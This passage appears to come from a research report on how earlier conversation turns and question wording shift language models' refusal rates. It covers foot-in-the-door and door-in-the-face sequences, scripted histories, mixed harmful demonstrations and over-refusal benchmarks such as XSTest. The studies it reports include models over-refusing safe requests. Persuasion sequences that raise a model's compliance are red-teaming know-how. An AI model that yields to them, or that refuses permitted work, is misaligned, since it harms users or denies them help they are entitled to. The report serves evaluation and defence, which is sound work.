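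One experiment shows the difference from survey research clearly, because the favour was taking part in a survey. Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, asked people to answer 30 questions by telephone. A third of those who received only this request agreed. Agreement was 51.9% among people first asked to answer 8 questions, and 21.9% among those first asked to answer 50, a request large enough to ensure refusal. The experiment measured whether people agreed to be interviewed, whereas a question order effect would have been a change in their answers during the interview.

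The usual explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect is consistency. People who have just helped come to see themselves as helpful, or want their next act to match the last one. If models behave similarly, a harmless history should raise compliance, mainly with requests related to the ones they have already granted. But copying would produce almost the same figures that Snyder and Cunningham found. With r = 0.3 and direct compliance of 33.3%, the formula gives 53% after a granted request and 23% after a refused one. Each group had only about 30 people, so the match is rough, but the experiment can't distinguish copying from a wish to be consistent.

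Evidence that the foot-in-the-door effect requires related requests is weak even in people. In *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, Seligman, Miller and colleagues (1976) expected the effect only when both requests concerned the same issue, but found that similarity made no difference.

The identity of the requester may matter more. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the larger request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person or a different one made it. Compliance was lower than in the control group when the same person asked again immediately, and higher in the other three combinations. A chat is most like the case where compliance fell, so if the result carried over to models, harmless requests would make them less compliant.

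The foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face effects are both small on average. Dillard and colleagues (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the earlier studies and found correlations with compliance of 0.17 and 0.15 respectively, even under the best conditions. If 25% of people comply with a direct request and the groups are equal in size, those correlations correspond to compliance of about 41% and 39%. Cialdini's original door-in-the-face figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.35, more than twice the average. A later meta-analysis, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, found a correlation of 0.14 for what people agreed to do and 0.08 for what they then did. This gap doesn't arise when a chat model is asked for text, because it carries out the request in its reply.

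Direct replications support the door-in-the-face effect more than the foot-in-the-door effect. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated Cialdini's experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*. Their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, reports that the effect held among 410 people in Cologne. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that Freedman and Fraser's procedure worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

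Dillard and colleagues also found that both effects require a prosocial topic, such as volunteering for a charity. A harmful request is close to the opposite, so the research on favours gives a reason to test for a history effect but little reason to expect one of a particular size.

### Why a harmful request might stand out

A harmless history contains no refusal, so the door-in-the-face effect doesn't apply to it directly, but the perceptual contrast explanation of the effect does. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, proposed that the smaller request seems easier compared with the larger one. Cialdini and colleagues had instead thought that people feel obliged to make a concession to someone who has just reduced a demand.

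In one experiment, a caller asked students by telephone to volunteer for two hours at a mental health agency. Of the students who received only this request, 28.6% agreed. Among students who had first refused to volunteer for two hours a week for two years, 76.5% agreed. Two other groups first refused to do two hours of one kind of work, then were asked to do two hours of another kind. When the caller described the second job as easier for the student, 78.9% agreed. When the caller described it as less useful to himself, which made the request a concession, 40.0% agreed, not significantly more than with a single request.

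These groups had only 17 to 21 students each, and other results are evidence against a simple contrast effect. Cialdini and colleagues found no increase in compliance when they offered the large and small requests together, or when a different person made the second request. Miller and colleagues replied that people may have to consider and refuse the large request before they use it as a standard of comparison, and that people have no reason to compare requests from unconnected people.

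If contrast works in both directions, a history of harmless requests should lower compliance. A request for help with a fraud would look worse after questions about recipes and grammar than it would alone, much as support for abortion fell in surveys that asked about a more compelling reason first. But Miller and colleagues also cite research in which judgements moved away from a standard of comparison only when it was far outside the normal range, and moved towards it when it was closer. If so, very mild requests would make a model less compliant, while requests almost as sensitive as the target might make it more compliant.

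### Controls that separate the predictions

Comparing compliance with the target request with and without a harmless history can't identify the cause of an increase, because repetition, inference and consistency all predict one. An unchanged rate doesn't show that a stable response style is the only influence either. If repetition added 7.5 percentage points and contrast removed 7.5, compliance would remain at 25%.

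Other conversation histories can separate these causes. Jordan's design includes a harmless question on the same topic, which the model answers, and a request on a different topic, which it refuses. Researchers can add more controls by scripting the model's earlier replies.

| Cause | Compliance after answered harmless requests | Control condition | Result in the control if the cause is at work |
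|---|---|---|---|
| Stable response style | No change | Text of equal length with no requests | No change |
| Repetition | Rises | The same requests, each followed by a refusal | Falls, or doesn't change if only grants carry over |
| Inference about the user | Rises for harmful and safe borderline requests | The same turns, attributed to a different user | No change |
| Contrast | Falls | Answered requests almost as sensitive as the target | Falls less, or rises |
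| Consistency | Rises, mainly for related requests | Answered harmless requests on an unrelated topic | Rises little or not at all |

The text without requests is needed because length alone may matter, as it did when Hadeliya and colleagues added random padding to agent tasks. The scripted refusals are especially useful for separating repetition from inference. A user who asks for a soup recipe gives the same evidence about their intentions whether the model supplies it or refuses, so of the two, only inference predicts a rise after the refusals.

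In this control, however, refusing a soup recipe is so odd that the model might conclude that the conversation has unusually strict rules. Attributing the earlier turns to another user avoids that problem. Inference should then have little effect, but copying should continue because the model's own previous response is the same.

Any such experiment needs safe borderline requests to measure d' and c, but these requests don't separate inference from copying, because both raise compliance with them. Comparing related and unrelated questions doesn't fully isolate consistency either, because a related question often reveals more about the user's purpose. If only related questions raise compliance, the model may be acting consistently, or it may have learned something relevant about that purpose.

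### When the answer should depend on the history

That last possibility is a reason not to treat every history effect as an error. Earlier turns can rightly change what a request means or what a model should believe about the person making it.

Suppose a user has been asking about Unix, an operating system in which a running program (the parent) can start others (its children). The user then asks how to kill the children without killing the parent. The question is alarming on its own, but after the earlier turns it is a routine question about computing. A model that always refused it alone and always answered it in context would have a history effect of +100 percentage points, and its decision in context would be right every time.

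A user might get help with a soup recipe and a spreadsheet, then ask for an email that impersonates a bank to collect customers' passwords. The earlier turns don't change what the request means or what the email could do, so the model should refuse with or without them.

Even this history is evidence, because a person who asks about soup is less likely to be a criminal, but it should matter only when the request itself leaves real doubt. In the earlier example, five harmless requests lowered the chance of a harmful request from 5.9% to 1.2%, or from odds of about 1 to 16 to about 1 to 84. The wording of the new request then multiplies those odds.

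If such wording is 20 times as common in harmful requests as in safe ones, the odds that the request is harmful fall from about 5 to 4 in favour to about 4 to 1 against, which could reasonably change the answer. If the wording is 1,000 times as common in harmful requests, the odds fall from 63 to 1 in favour to 12 to 1 in favour, and refusing is still the better choice.

Even the smaller adjustment depends on users not choosing their opening requests strategically. If people with bad intentions always begin with five harmless requests, those requests are not evidence of good intentions. The chance that the next request is harmful stays at about 5.9%, so the model should be as cautious as it was at the start.

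An experiment on unwarranted history effects therefore needs target requests that are clearly harmful and have the same meaning in any conversation. Hiding the earlier turns from the judges, as Jordan did, works well for such requests, but for the question about Unix it would remove the information that makes the request safe.

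## Experiments on earlier requests and compliance

Two 2026 studies gave the same models identical requests after different conversation histories. Jordan asked for opinions that models often decline to give, and Yang and colleagues asked questions about computer security. All three predicted outcomes occurred across the two studies, with compliance rising in some cases, falling in others and staying the same in others.

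### A harmless question before a request for an opinion

Each of Jordan's 60 target requests is for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all available to the public in August 2026, received every request ten times under each of four conversation histories. One history was empty. Another began with a neutral factual question from the user about the same class of institutions, which the model answered. The other two began with a request that Jordan had designed for models to refuse. In one, this was a much larger version of the target request, and in the other, it was the larger version of a different request on an unrelated topic. The models wrote all their own replies.

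The table gives the compliance rate when users asked directly and the change, in percentage points, after each of the other histories.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a refused larger request | After an unrelated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +36.5 | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +13.7 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +25.8 | +10.7 |
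| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.7 | +16.7 | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −16.0 | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −15.5 | −23.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | +5.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −23.0 | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −2.2 | −11.8 |

The last column comes from a separate run with its own direct condition, where compliance was within 2.1 points of the figures shown.

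Asking the harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in seven. The other two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, complied so rarely when asked directly that their rates had little room to fall. In some models, the question almost eliminated compliance. Haiku 4.5, for example, complied in 179 of 600 conversations when asked directly and in 2 of 600 after the harmless question.

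The models' reasons for refusing may explain the fall. Two AI coding agents read direct refusals of the 60 requests, and for 53 of them both agents attributed the refusal to a lack of evidence. A model that has just given careful facts about airlines may apply the same standard of evidence to its next reply, and an unsupported opinion doesn't meet that standard. In that case, we can infer little from the fall about requests that models refuse for being harmful.

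The opinions are not dangerous either. Jordan points out that, under developers' published guidelines, the topic of these questions is not a reason to refuse them. Lower compliance here is therefore closer to over-refusal than to better safety. The set of requests is also narrow. All 60 follow one template, language models helped write them, and Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four direct attempts.

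### A refused request before a smaller one

After a larger request was refused, compliance with the smaller one rose on four of Anthropic's five models and fell on the fifth, Haiku 4.5, as well as on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes on the other two models were not significant. The rise on Opus 5 was slightly larger than the 33 points in Cialdini's original door-in-the-face experiment with people. Differences in compliance with direct requests don't explain the split, since Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar rates, yet the effect was more positive on Opus 5 for 50 of the 60 requests and more negative for only one. Capability doesn't seem to explain it either, because compliance fell on the largest models from OpenAI and Google.

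Both judges rated Opus 5's reply to the larger request as a plain refusal in only 57.5% of these conversations. After those refusals, it complied with the target request 42.3% of the time. In the remaining conversations, many of which already contained part of what the user wanted, it complied at least 97% of the time. Some of the 36.5-point rise may therefore come from the model continuing something it had already begun. But this doesn't explain most of the rise, which was still 27 or 34 points, depending on how the requests were weighted, when Jordan kept only the conversations with a refusal.

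Every model complied more often when the target request was a smaller version of the one it had just refused than when the refused request was unrelated. The difference ranged from 0.7 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely complied in either case, to 22.8 on Sonnet 5, and it was significant on seven of the nine models. The effect of having refused anything at all varied much more between models. It raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 on Haiku 4.5.

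Jordan suggests that models try to stay consistent with the reasons for their own refusal. A model that declined to rank every airline as a matter of fact can still name one as a matter of opinion without contradicting itself. Alternatively, some models may have recognised the larger request as a persuasion tactic and become more cautious. There is no direct evidence of this, since none of the 5,400 replies to the target request after a refused larger request mentioned persuasion.

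### Requests from refusal benchmarks

Jordan repeated the experiment with requests from public refusal benchmarks. Six models received 7,664 prompts from ten collections. From the safe and controversial collections, Jordan selected the prompts that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, because an effect of the history would not be visible on prompts the model always refused or always answered. This left 399 model-request pairs, each tested once under each history.

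On these requests, the fall in compliance after a harmless question disappeared. Subtracting Jordan's published contrasts gives no change on Opus 5 or Haiku 4.5, +3.8 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, +5.3 on GPT-5 mini and −2.8 on Gemini 3 Flash. Across these five models, 7 more conversations out of 390 ended in compliance, a rise of 1.8 points with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. This total leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only nine usable requests.

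A refused larger request did not significantly raise compliance on any model either. The largest rise was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. Compliance fell by 13.3 points on Opus 5, though with only 30 requests the interval runs from −33 to +7. An unrelated refusal lowered compliance by 6 to 28 points on all five models, including Opus 5, where it had raised compliance with requests for opinions. The effect of a refusal therefore depends on both the request and the model.

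Most of the benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, whereas the opinion requests asked only for a judgement. To test how much this difference matters, Jordan had 265 of the refused requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference.

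The new versions didn't ask for the usable content, so the models hadn't become willing to supply it. None of the original requests came from the harmful collections. Jordan didn't test rewordings that still asked for usable content, so the change of wording may have contributed to the result. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep the target request identical in every condition, because a small change in what a user asks for could easily have a larger effect than any of the histories.

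Whether an earlier request raises or lowers compliance also seems to depend on the type of request that follows. In a comparison across six models, a refused larger request raised compliance with a later request by 20.5 points when the later request asked for a judgement or explanation, and lowered it by 11.7 points when it asked for usable content. The comparison ran only one conversation per request in each condition, so the directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes.

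### Scripted refusals and acceptances

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, 3R-Bench, consists of 150 questions that people posted on a public forum about computer security. Three experts classed 50 as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk. A question is ambiguous if the same help could serve an attacker or a defender, or if it is unclear whether the user has permission. Two of the eight models were from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three from Chinese developers.

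For the ambiguous questions, the researchers scripted conversation histories in which the assistant had already accepted or refused the same request twice. The table shows the outcomes of 400 conversations under each condition.

| History | Refused | Bounded assistance | Complied | Blocked by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 76 | 301 | 14 |
| Scripted refusals | 35 | 128 | 231 | 6 |
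| Scripted acceptances | 7 | 57 | 324 | 12 |

Compliance was 75.3% when users asked directly, 57.8% after the scripted refusals and 81.0% after the scripted acceptances. Most of the change was between full and bounded assistance. After the acceptances, there were 23 more compliant conversations than when users asked directly, but only 2 fewer refusals.

Compliance fell after refusals more reliably than it rose after acceptances. The fall occurred on all eight models, and again in a repeat with 20 requests and three replies per condition on five models. The rise did not reappear in that repeat, where compliance was 93.0% when the request was made directly and 90.0% after acceptances, although the high direct rate left little room for a rise. In a different repeat, with ten requests on all eight models, acceptances raised compliance by 6 to 10 points in each of three rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6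 was an exception in the main experiment, where its compliance fell from 47 of 50 to 35 after it had apparently accepted the request twice.

Yang and colleagues conclude that refusals have a stronger effect than acceptances, but this depends on how strength is measured. Acceptances raised compliance by 5.75 points out of a possible 24.75, and refusals lowered it by 17.5 out of a possible 75.25, so both changes are 23% of the maximum. The copying model predicts this if language models repeat acceptances and refusals equally often, with a probability r of 0.23. If the history instead moves the criterion, refusals had the stronger effect, moving it by 0.49 compared with 0.20 for acceptances.

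The models answered 397 of 400 benign questions after scripted refusals, which fits a shift in the criterion better than indiscriminate copying. If they had repeated 23% of refusals whatever the request, they would have answered only about 305. A criterion shift of 0.49 would have left about 393 answered, assuming 99.5% compliance when users asked directly. Both predictions are rough because they pool eight models, but the copying prediction is far from the observed number.

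The scripted acceptances are a poor substitute for harmless requests because the assistant appears to have already granted the request that the experiment measures. The researchers also ran a smaller control that is closer to an ordinary history. For 20 ambiguous questions, they compared the refusals and acceptances with a history of similar length in which the assistant had accepted an unrelated request about password resets. The models complied in 67 of 160 conversations after refusals, 108 after the unrelated acceptances and 123 after the related ones.

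The control has no direct condition, so the 108 don't show whether unrelated help makes models more compliant. We could estimate direct compliance from the main experiment in two ways, but they give opposite results. Direct compliance there was 17.5 points above compliance after refusals, which would put it at 59% in the control and imply that the unrelated acceptances raised compliance by 8 points. It was also 5.75 points below compliance after related acceptances, which would put it at 71% and imply that the unrelated acceptances lowered compliance by 4 points. The control does show that an unrelated acceptance has a very different effect from a refusal.

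### Working through a task in stages

In another part of the study, Yang and colleagues scripted a dialogue that worked through each security task in stages before the user asked for a further version of the result. Across 75 questions and eight models, compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, although the assistant's earlier help with related steps might be expected to raise it. Compliance was 60.3% when the user also reported that the previous result had failed. In a smaller repeat, the fall was larger, from 78.0% to 39.0%.

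Compliance fell for all three classes of question.

| Questions | Complied when asked directly, of 200 | Complied after the staged dialogue, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 199 | 180 |
| Ambiguous | 144 | 99 |
| High-risk | 102 | 64 |

These counts allow a rough calculation of d' and c under two histories. If everything short of full compliance counts as a refusal, the refusal rate rose from 49% to 68% for high-risk questions and from 0.5% to 10% for benign ones. The criterion, c, fell from 1.30 to 0.41, a change well outside its margin of error of about 0.4, so the models became much more cautious. Discriminability, d', fell from 2.55 to 1.75, a change barely outside its margin of 0.8. That margin is wide because the refusal rate for benign questions asked directly depends on a single reply. Pooling models with different thresholds also distorts both numbers.

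Compliance rose on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, but much of that rise came from the provider's filter, which blocked 29 of the direct requests and none of the staged ones. Excluding those 29, compliance across all the models falls by about 20 points instead of 17. A staged dialogue can therefore make a model more cautious while making the provider's filter less likely to block the request.

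An automated text search found references to the earlier conversation in 57 of the 105 replies that changed from compliance to refusal, and in 14 of the 298 that stayed compliant. The extra turns may have made the overall task clearer to some models. However, compliance also fell for benign questions, which suggests a more general caution. The final message was also worded differently from the direct request, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the earlier conversation.

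### Harmless exchanges before harmful requests

In both studies, the histories closest to ordinary use came before target requests that were not clearly dangerous. Dai and Patel (2026) tested four open-weight models on 1,404 harmful requests in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* Each request followed scripted exchanges in which an assistant always helped the user. Most histories mixed harmless exchanges with harmful ones. Dai and Patel added harmless exchanges while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed, which let them measure the effect of the harmless ones.

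They fitted a logistic regression to the results to estimate how harmless exchanges affect the odds of compliance. The table converts their estimates to the change in the odds each time the number of harmless exchanges roughly doubles.

| Model | Complied when asked directly | Change in the odds of compliance per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −13% |
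| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −1%, not significant |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +2% |

Harmless exchanges lowered compliance with harmful requests on two models, had no clear effect on one and raised it very slightly on another. With 64 exchanges, a quarter of them harmful, Llama's compliance was 10.5 points below its rate for direct requests. Its compliance rose as the harmful share grew, so a purely harmless history would probably also lower it below the direct rate. Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless exchanges strengthen the impression that the assistant is both helpful and harmless.

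The harmless exchanges in the main results came from general chat and mostly had nothing to do with safety, so this experiment is the closest available to a test of unrelated harmless requests. However, another model had written the assistant's replies, and the automated classifier only distinguished refusals from everything else, so partial help counted as compliance. The four models are also much smaller than the frontier models most people use.

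OLMo's developer has published versions of the model from several stages of training, and Dai and Patel tested three of them. In the version trained on sample conversations alone, each doubling of the number of earlier harmless exchanges raised the odds of complying with a harmful request by about 7%. At that stage, the model had something like a response set for complying. The effect disappeared after the next stage, preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on pairs of replies so that it produces the better one more often. OLMo is only one model, but the result suggests that whether harmless requests make a model more compliant depends on its training.

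*ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for turning flat refusals into constructive alternatives, measured a signal inside a model that is associated with refusal. The signal was active for 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and for 89.5% when the model had first answered a harmless question on the same topic. This 3.5-point drop is consistent with a slight increase in compliance, but the test didn't measure compliance, and a weaker signal doesn't always change the reply.

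### Scoring the five predictions

The table shows how many models' compliance moved in each predicted direction when harmless turns came first. Its columns combine the results of Jordan's two experiments and the one by Dai and Patel.

| Predicted effect | Causes that predict it | Opinion requests (nine models) | Benchmark requests (five models) | Harmful requests (four models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
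| No change | Stable response style | 0 | 5, within the margin of error | 1 |
| Rise | Repetition, inference about the user, consistency | 0 | 0 | 1, slightly |
| Fall | Contrast | 9, of which 7 significantly | 0 | 2 |

Contrast best predicts the direction of the effects, but there is reason to doubt that it causes them. It should also make an ordinary request look better after an extreme one. Yet an unrelated refused request raised compliance significantly on only two of Jordan's nine models and lowered it significantly on five. Contrast also predicts a smaller fall in compliance when the earlier requests are almost as sensitive as the target, but Dai and Patel found broadly the same pattern whether the harmless exchanges came from general chat or from safe requests that sounded sensitive. The standard of evidence explains Jordan's fall on opinion requests at least as well as contrast does,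 and it also explains why the fall disappeared on benchmark requests.

A stable response style alone could explain the results on benchmark requests, but not those on opinion requests. Response styles clearly exist, since direct compliance with the same 60 opinion requests ranged from 3.7% to 58.8%.

Repetition predicts the results after refusals better than the results after grants. Compliance fell after scripted refusals on all eight models that Yang and colleagues tested, and after unrelated refusals on all five models with enough benchmark requests. But compliance with the opinion requests also fell after an answered harmless question, when repetition predicts that it should rise.

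Dai and Patel also found that a model can copy the format of earlier replies without copying the decision to help. When every earlier reply began with the same neutral word, Llama-3.1-8B began 86.9% of its refusals with that word too. Gemma almost never used the earlier format when it refused.

The results mostly count against the idea that models infer from earlier requests how dangerous a user is, but they are not decisive. In the numerical example with a 5.9% chance that a user's first request is harmful, one harmless question lowers the chance for the next request only to 3.6%. A model making this inference should therefore become only slightly more compliant, and Jordan's benchmark experiment was too small to rule out such an increase. Dai and Patel's results are harder to reconcile with inference. Adding harmless exchanges to a history that contains harmful ones should make the user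 seem less dangerous, yet compliance fell on Llama and Gemma.

Models use information from earlier turns when it bears on the decision. *DailySafe* (2026) tested four recent models on 60 everyday situations in which one earlier message determined whether the user's plan was safe, for example by giving the height of a vehicle that had to fit into a garage. The models supported the plan in 3% to 17% of trials when the earlier message implied a danger and in 71% to 85% when it didn't. The final request and the assistant's earlier replies were the same in both versions, so copying those replies can't explain the difference. However, the models were inferring facts about a situation, and they may not infer a user's intentions in the same way.

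Information about the user can also make a model more cautious in general. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), adding a short biography of the user tended to increase refusals of harmful tasks, but it also increased refusals of benign tasks on several models, which looks like a lower criterion for refusing. The effect was strongest when the biography disclosed a mental health condition. Such a disclosure is little evidence of bad intentions, so models' inferences about users may be unreasonable.

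The results fit consistency better when the earlier request resembles the target than when it is harmless. In Yang and colleagues' control, accepting related requests produced 9.4 points more compliance than accepting unrelated ones. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, found across three models that earlier agreement to a smaller request of the same kind also raised compliance with objectionable requests. But granting an earlier request on the same topic is evidently not enough to raise compliance. Jordan's harmless question was on the same topic as the target and still lowered compliance, and so did Yang and colleagues' staged dialogue on six of eight models.

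None of the five predictions fits every experiment, and the direction of the effect varies between models. Armstrong also found that the coupling between answers to survey questions changed direction with the model, its training and even the system prompt. The survey literature would have helped a researcher list possible effects and choose controls, but not predict the result for a particular model.

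Jordan notes that adding a condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic would separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of refusing. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested that condition on frontier models with clearly harmful targets and a direct request as the baseline.

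## Balanced keying and order randomization in refusal tests

Balanced keying works on questionnaires because statements have opposites, which requests lack. The reverse of "Write me a limerick" would be "Don't write me a limerick", and a model can comply with that by doing nothing.

Researchers can balance a refusal test without reversing the request itself. They can pair each harmful request with a similar safe one, ask the model both whether it should answer the request and whether it should refuse, or ask the grader both whether the reply complies and whether it refuses.

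### Matched safe and harmful requests

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions in ten groups of 25, and 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Each unsafe question has one safe partner, except in the four groups about discrimination and privacy, where it has two.

The pairs resemble forward and reverse items because the right response changes while most of the wording stays the same. A model that refuses whenever it sees "kill" will refuse both questions, and a model that always complies will answer both, so each gets only one of the two right. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models of the time often reacted to single words. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 safe questions about contexts such as sport and video games, although it mostly recognised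 the context.

The published counts are enough to calculate d' and c. The table includes only full refusals and uses the usual correction for rates near 0% and 100%.

| Model | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.74 | −1.07 |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.00 | −0.42 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.61 | 1.52 |
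| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.44 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.43 | −0.21 |

Llama 2 with its original prompt would have ranked first on the unsafe questions alone, and Mistral without a prompt would have ranked first on the safe ones alone. Those two have the most extreme criteria (c) in the table, and GPT-4 was better than either at distinguishing safe from unsafe questions (d'). Removing Llama 2's prompt changed c by about 0.6 and d' by about 0.3, so the prompt had mainly made the model more likely to refuse. Mistral's safety prompt changed c by about 1.4 but also raised d' by about 0.8 (±0.6).

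The choice of safe partner matters because one that no model ever refuses gives almost no information about the criterion. *The Safety Operator* (2026) notes that models almost never refuse a request that states a protective purpose, such as a question about how to prevent a crime. Its safe requests therefore leave out such purposes and share sensitive words with their harmful partners, and models refuse them about 18–20% of the time. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes pairs that keep the same event or institution and change only the task, from explaining the facts to persuading someone, so a model can't get both requests right by recognising the topic.

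Public pairs also lose value once developers train on them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which presents a training method for reducing over-refusal, uses XSTest's 250 safe questions as training data and also lists them among its tests. A good score could therefore mean that the model has learned those questions. Röttger and colleagues warned that passing XSTest doesn't establish a general strength, although failing it reveals a specific weakness. All of their questions are single English sentences with no prior conversation, so anyone studying the effects of conversation history would need to write new pairs.

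### Asking for the judgement both ways

A judgement about a request does have an opposite, so a researcher can ask both "Should an assistant answer this?" and "Should an assistant refuse this?" As with the "agree" and "disagree" questions in Braun's experiment, the two yes rates should add up to 100%. A higher total suggests a preference for "yes", and a lower total suggests a preference for "no".

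Dong and colleagues used this method to find out why models seem reluctant to act. Their test describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A rule calculates the right answer. Each situation has a whole number v, which gives its distance from normal, and each tool moves it up or down by one to three steps. The evidence for acting is the distance from normal before the tool is used minus the distance afterwards:

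evidence = |v| − |v + effect of the tool|

A humidifier adds 2, which brings a very dry room from −2 to normal, so the evidence is +2. The same humidifier moves a dangerously wet room from +3 to +5, so the evidence is −2. Using a tool is right whenever the evidence is above zero. Language models estimated what each tool does, but all the answers and scores come from the rule.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to the share of yes answers at each level of evidence. The steepness of the curve measures discriminability, and the point where it crosses 50% measures the criterion. In their paper, a higher criterion means a model acts less. If acting stands for complying, that is the opposite of this report's convention, in which a higher c means a model refuses less. Converting between the two reverses the sign of the criterion and leaves d' unchanged. The figures below use this report's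 convention, so a negative number means the model holds back when it should act.

With the usual wording, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion the test could measure well held back. They might have needed strong evidence before acting, or they might have preferred the word "no", since "yes" always meant acting. To separate these explanations, Dong and colleagues borrowed Cronbach's balanced key. They also asked 16 of the models whether using the tool would be unwise, whether it would be a mistake and whether the person should avoid it. If t is a model's readiness to act and n its preference for "no", then

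criterion with the usual wording = t − n

criterion with the reversed wordings = t + n

The average of the two is t, and half their difference is n. The three models in the table look almost identical until the wording is reversed.

| Model | Usual wording | Reversed wordings | Readiness to act (t) | Preference for "no" (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −2.50 | −3.10 | −2.80 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | −2.62 | −1.46 | −2.04 | +0.58 |
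| GLM-4-32B | −2.56 | +4.28 | +0.86 | +3.42 |

The evidence scale ends at 3 in each direction, so only the sign of values beyond that is reliable, but the models still differed clearly. Gemma 2 27B held back under both wordings. GLM-4-32B mostly said "no" under both, which made it look reluctant to act under the usual wording and eager under the reversed one. Three Qwen3.5 models did the same. The other twelve models stayed cautious after the correction.

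Paraphrasing the question wouldn't have revealed any of this. Dong and colleagues tried five other wordings in which "yes" still meant acting, such as asking whether the tool was appropriate, and at least 15 of the 16 models held back each time. They also applied the reversal to a model that returns a probability rather than an answer word. It showed no significant bias toward "no", which suggests that the reversal itself doesn't create one.

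Researchers can adapt the reversed wordings to refusal tests more easily than the evidence scale, because there is no rule for calculating how harmful a request is or where the scale's zero should be. A model's criterion may also not carry over from one task to another. Across 18 models, the correlations between the criterion on the original task and the criterion on three other tests of when to act were between −0.02 and +0.19. The correlation with a fourth test was +0.51, but that figure depended on three models.

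### Models that overlook the reversal

One objection to reversed questions is that language models misread negation. A model that treats "Should an assistant refuse this?" as "Should an assistant answer this?" will contradict itself even if it has no bias toward yes or no. Asking about both safe and harmful requests can reveal this error. Suppose three models give the following shares of yes answers.

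| Model | Answer it? Safe / harmful | Refuse it? Safe / harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% |
| Prefers "no" | 60% / 5% | 5% / 60% |
| Overlooks the reversal | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |

The model that prefers "no" still says "refuse" more often for harmful requests than for safe ones, while the model that overlooks the reversal says it more often for safe ones. If the test had only harmful requests, this second model would answer "yes" 20% of the time under both wordings and appear to strongly prefer "no". With only safe requests, it would answer "yes" 80% of the time under both and appear to strongly prefer "yes". Reversing the question is therefore safest when the test also includes matched harmful and safe requests.

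For two of the 16 models that Dong and colleagues tested, none of the three reversed wordings produced a usable curve. Hasan and colleagues' results changed a lot when they replaced "incorrect" with "not correct". Ordinary words such as "refuse", "avoid" and "mistake" are therefore probably safer than "not", but a researcher still has to check the reversed wording on each model.

### Predicted and actual refusals

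A more basic objection is that a model's opinion about a request may not match how it responds. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tested this on four models with 300 requests, each in three wordings. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation, and the study compared the reply with the prediction. Here d' measures how well the predictions separate refused requests from answered ones.

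| Model | d' of predictions | Correct predictions, all requests | Correct predictions, requests refused 20–40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 95.7% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | 80.0% | 55.6% |

The predictions are good overall but poor for borderline requests. On requests that a model refuses 20–40% of the time, always guessing "it will comply" would be right 60–80% of the time, and none of the models did better. A small shift in the criterion also changes the most replies on borderline requests, so a questionnaire would be least accurate where history effects are easiest to see.

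Llama 3.1 405B predicted refusal far too often, including for about 31% of the requests it almost always answered. It may have overestimated its own caution, or it may have favored answering "yes", since the question was always whether it would refuse. Asking half of the time whether it would comply could have distinguished these explanations.

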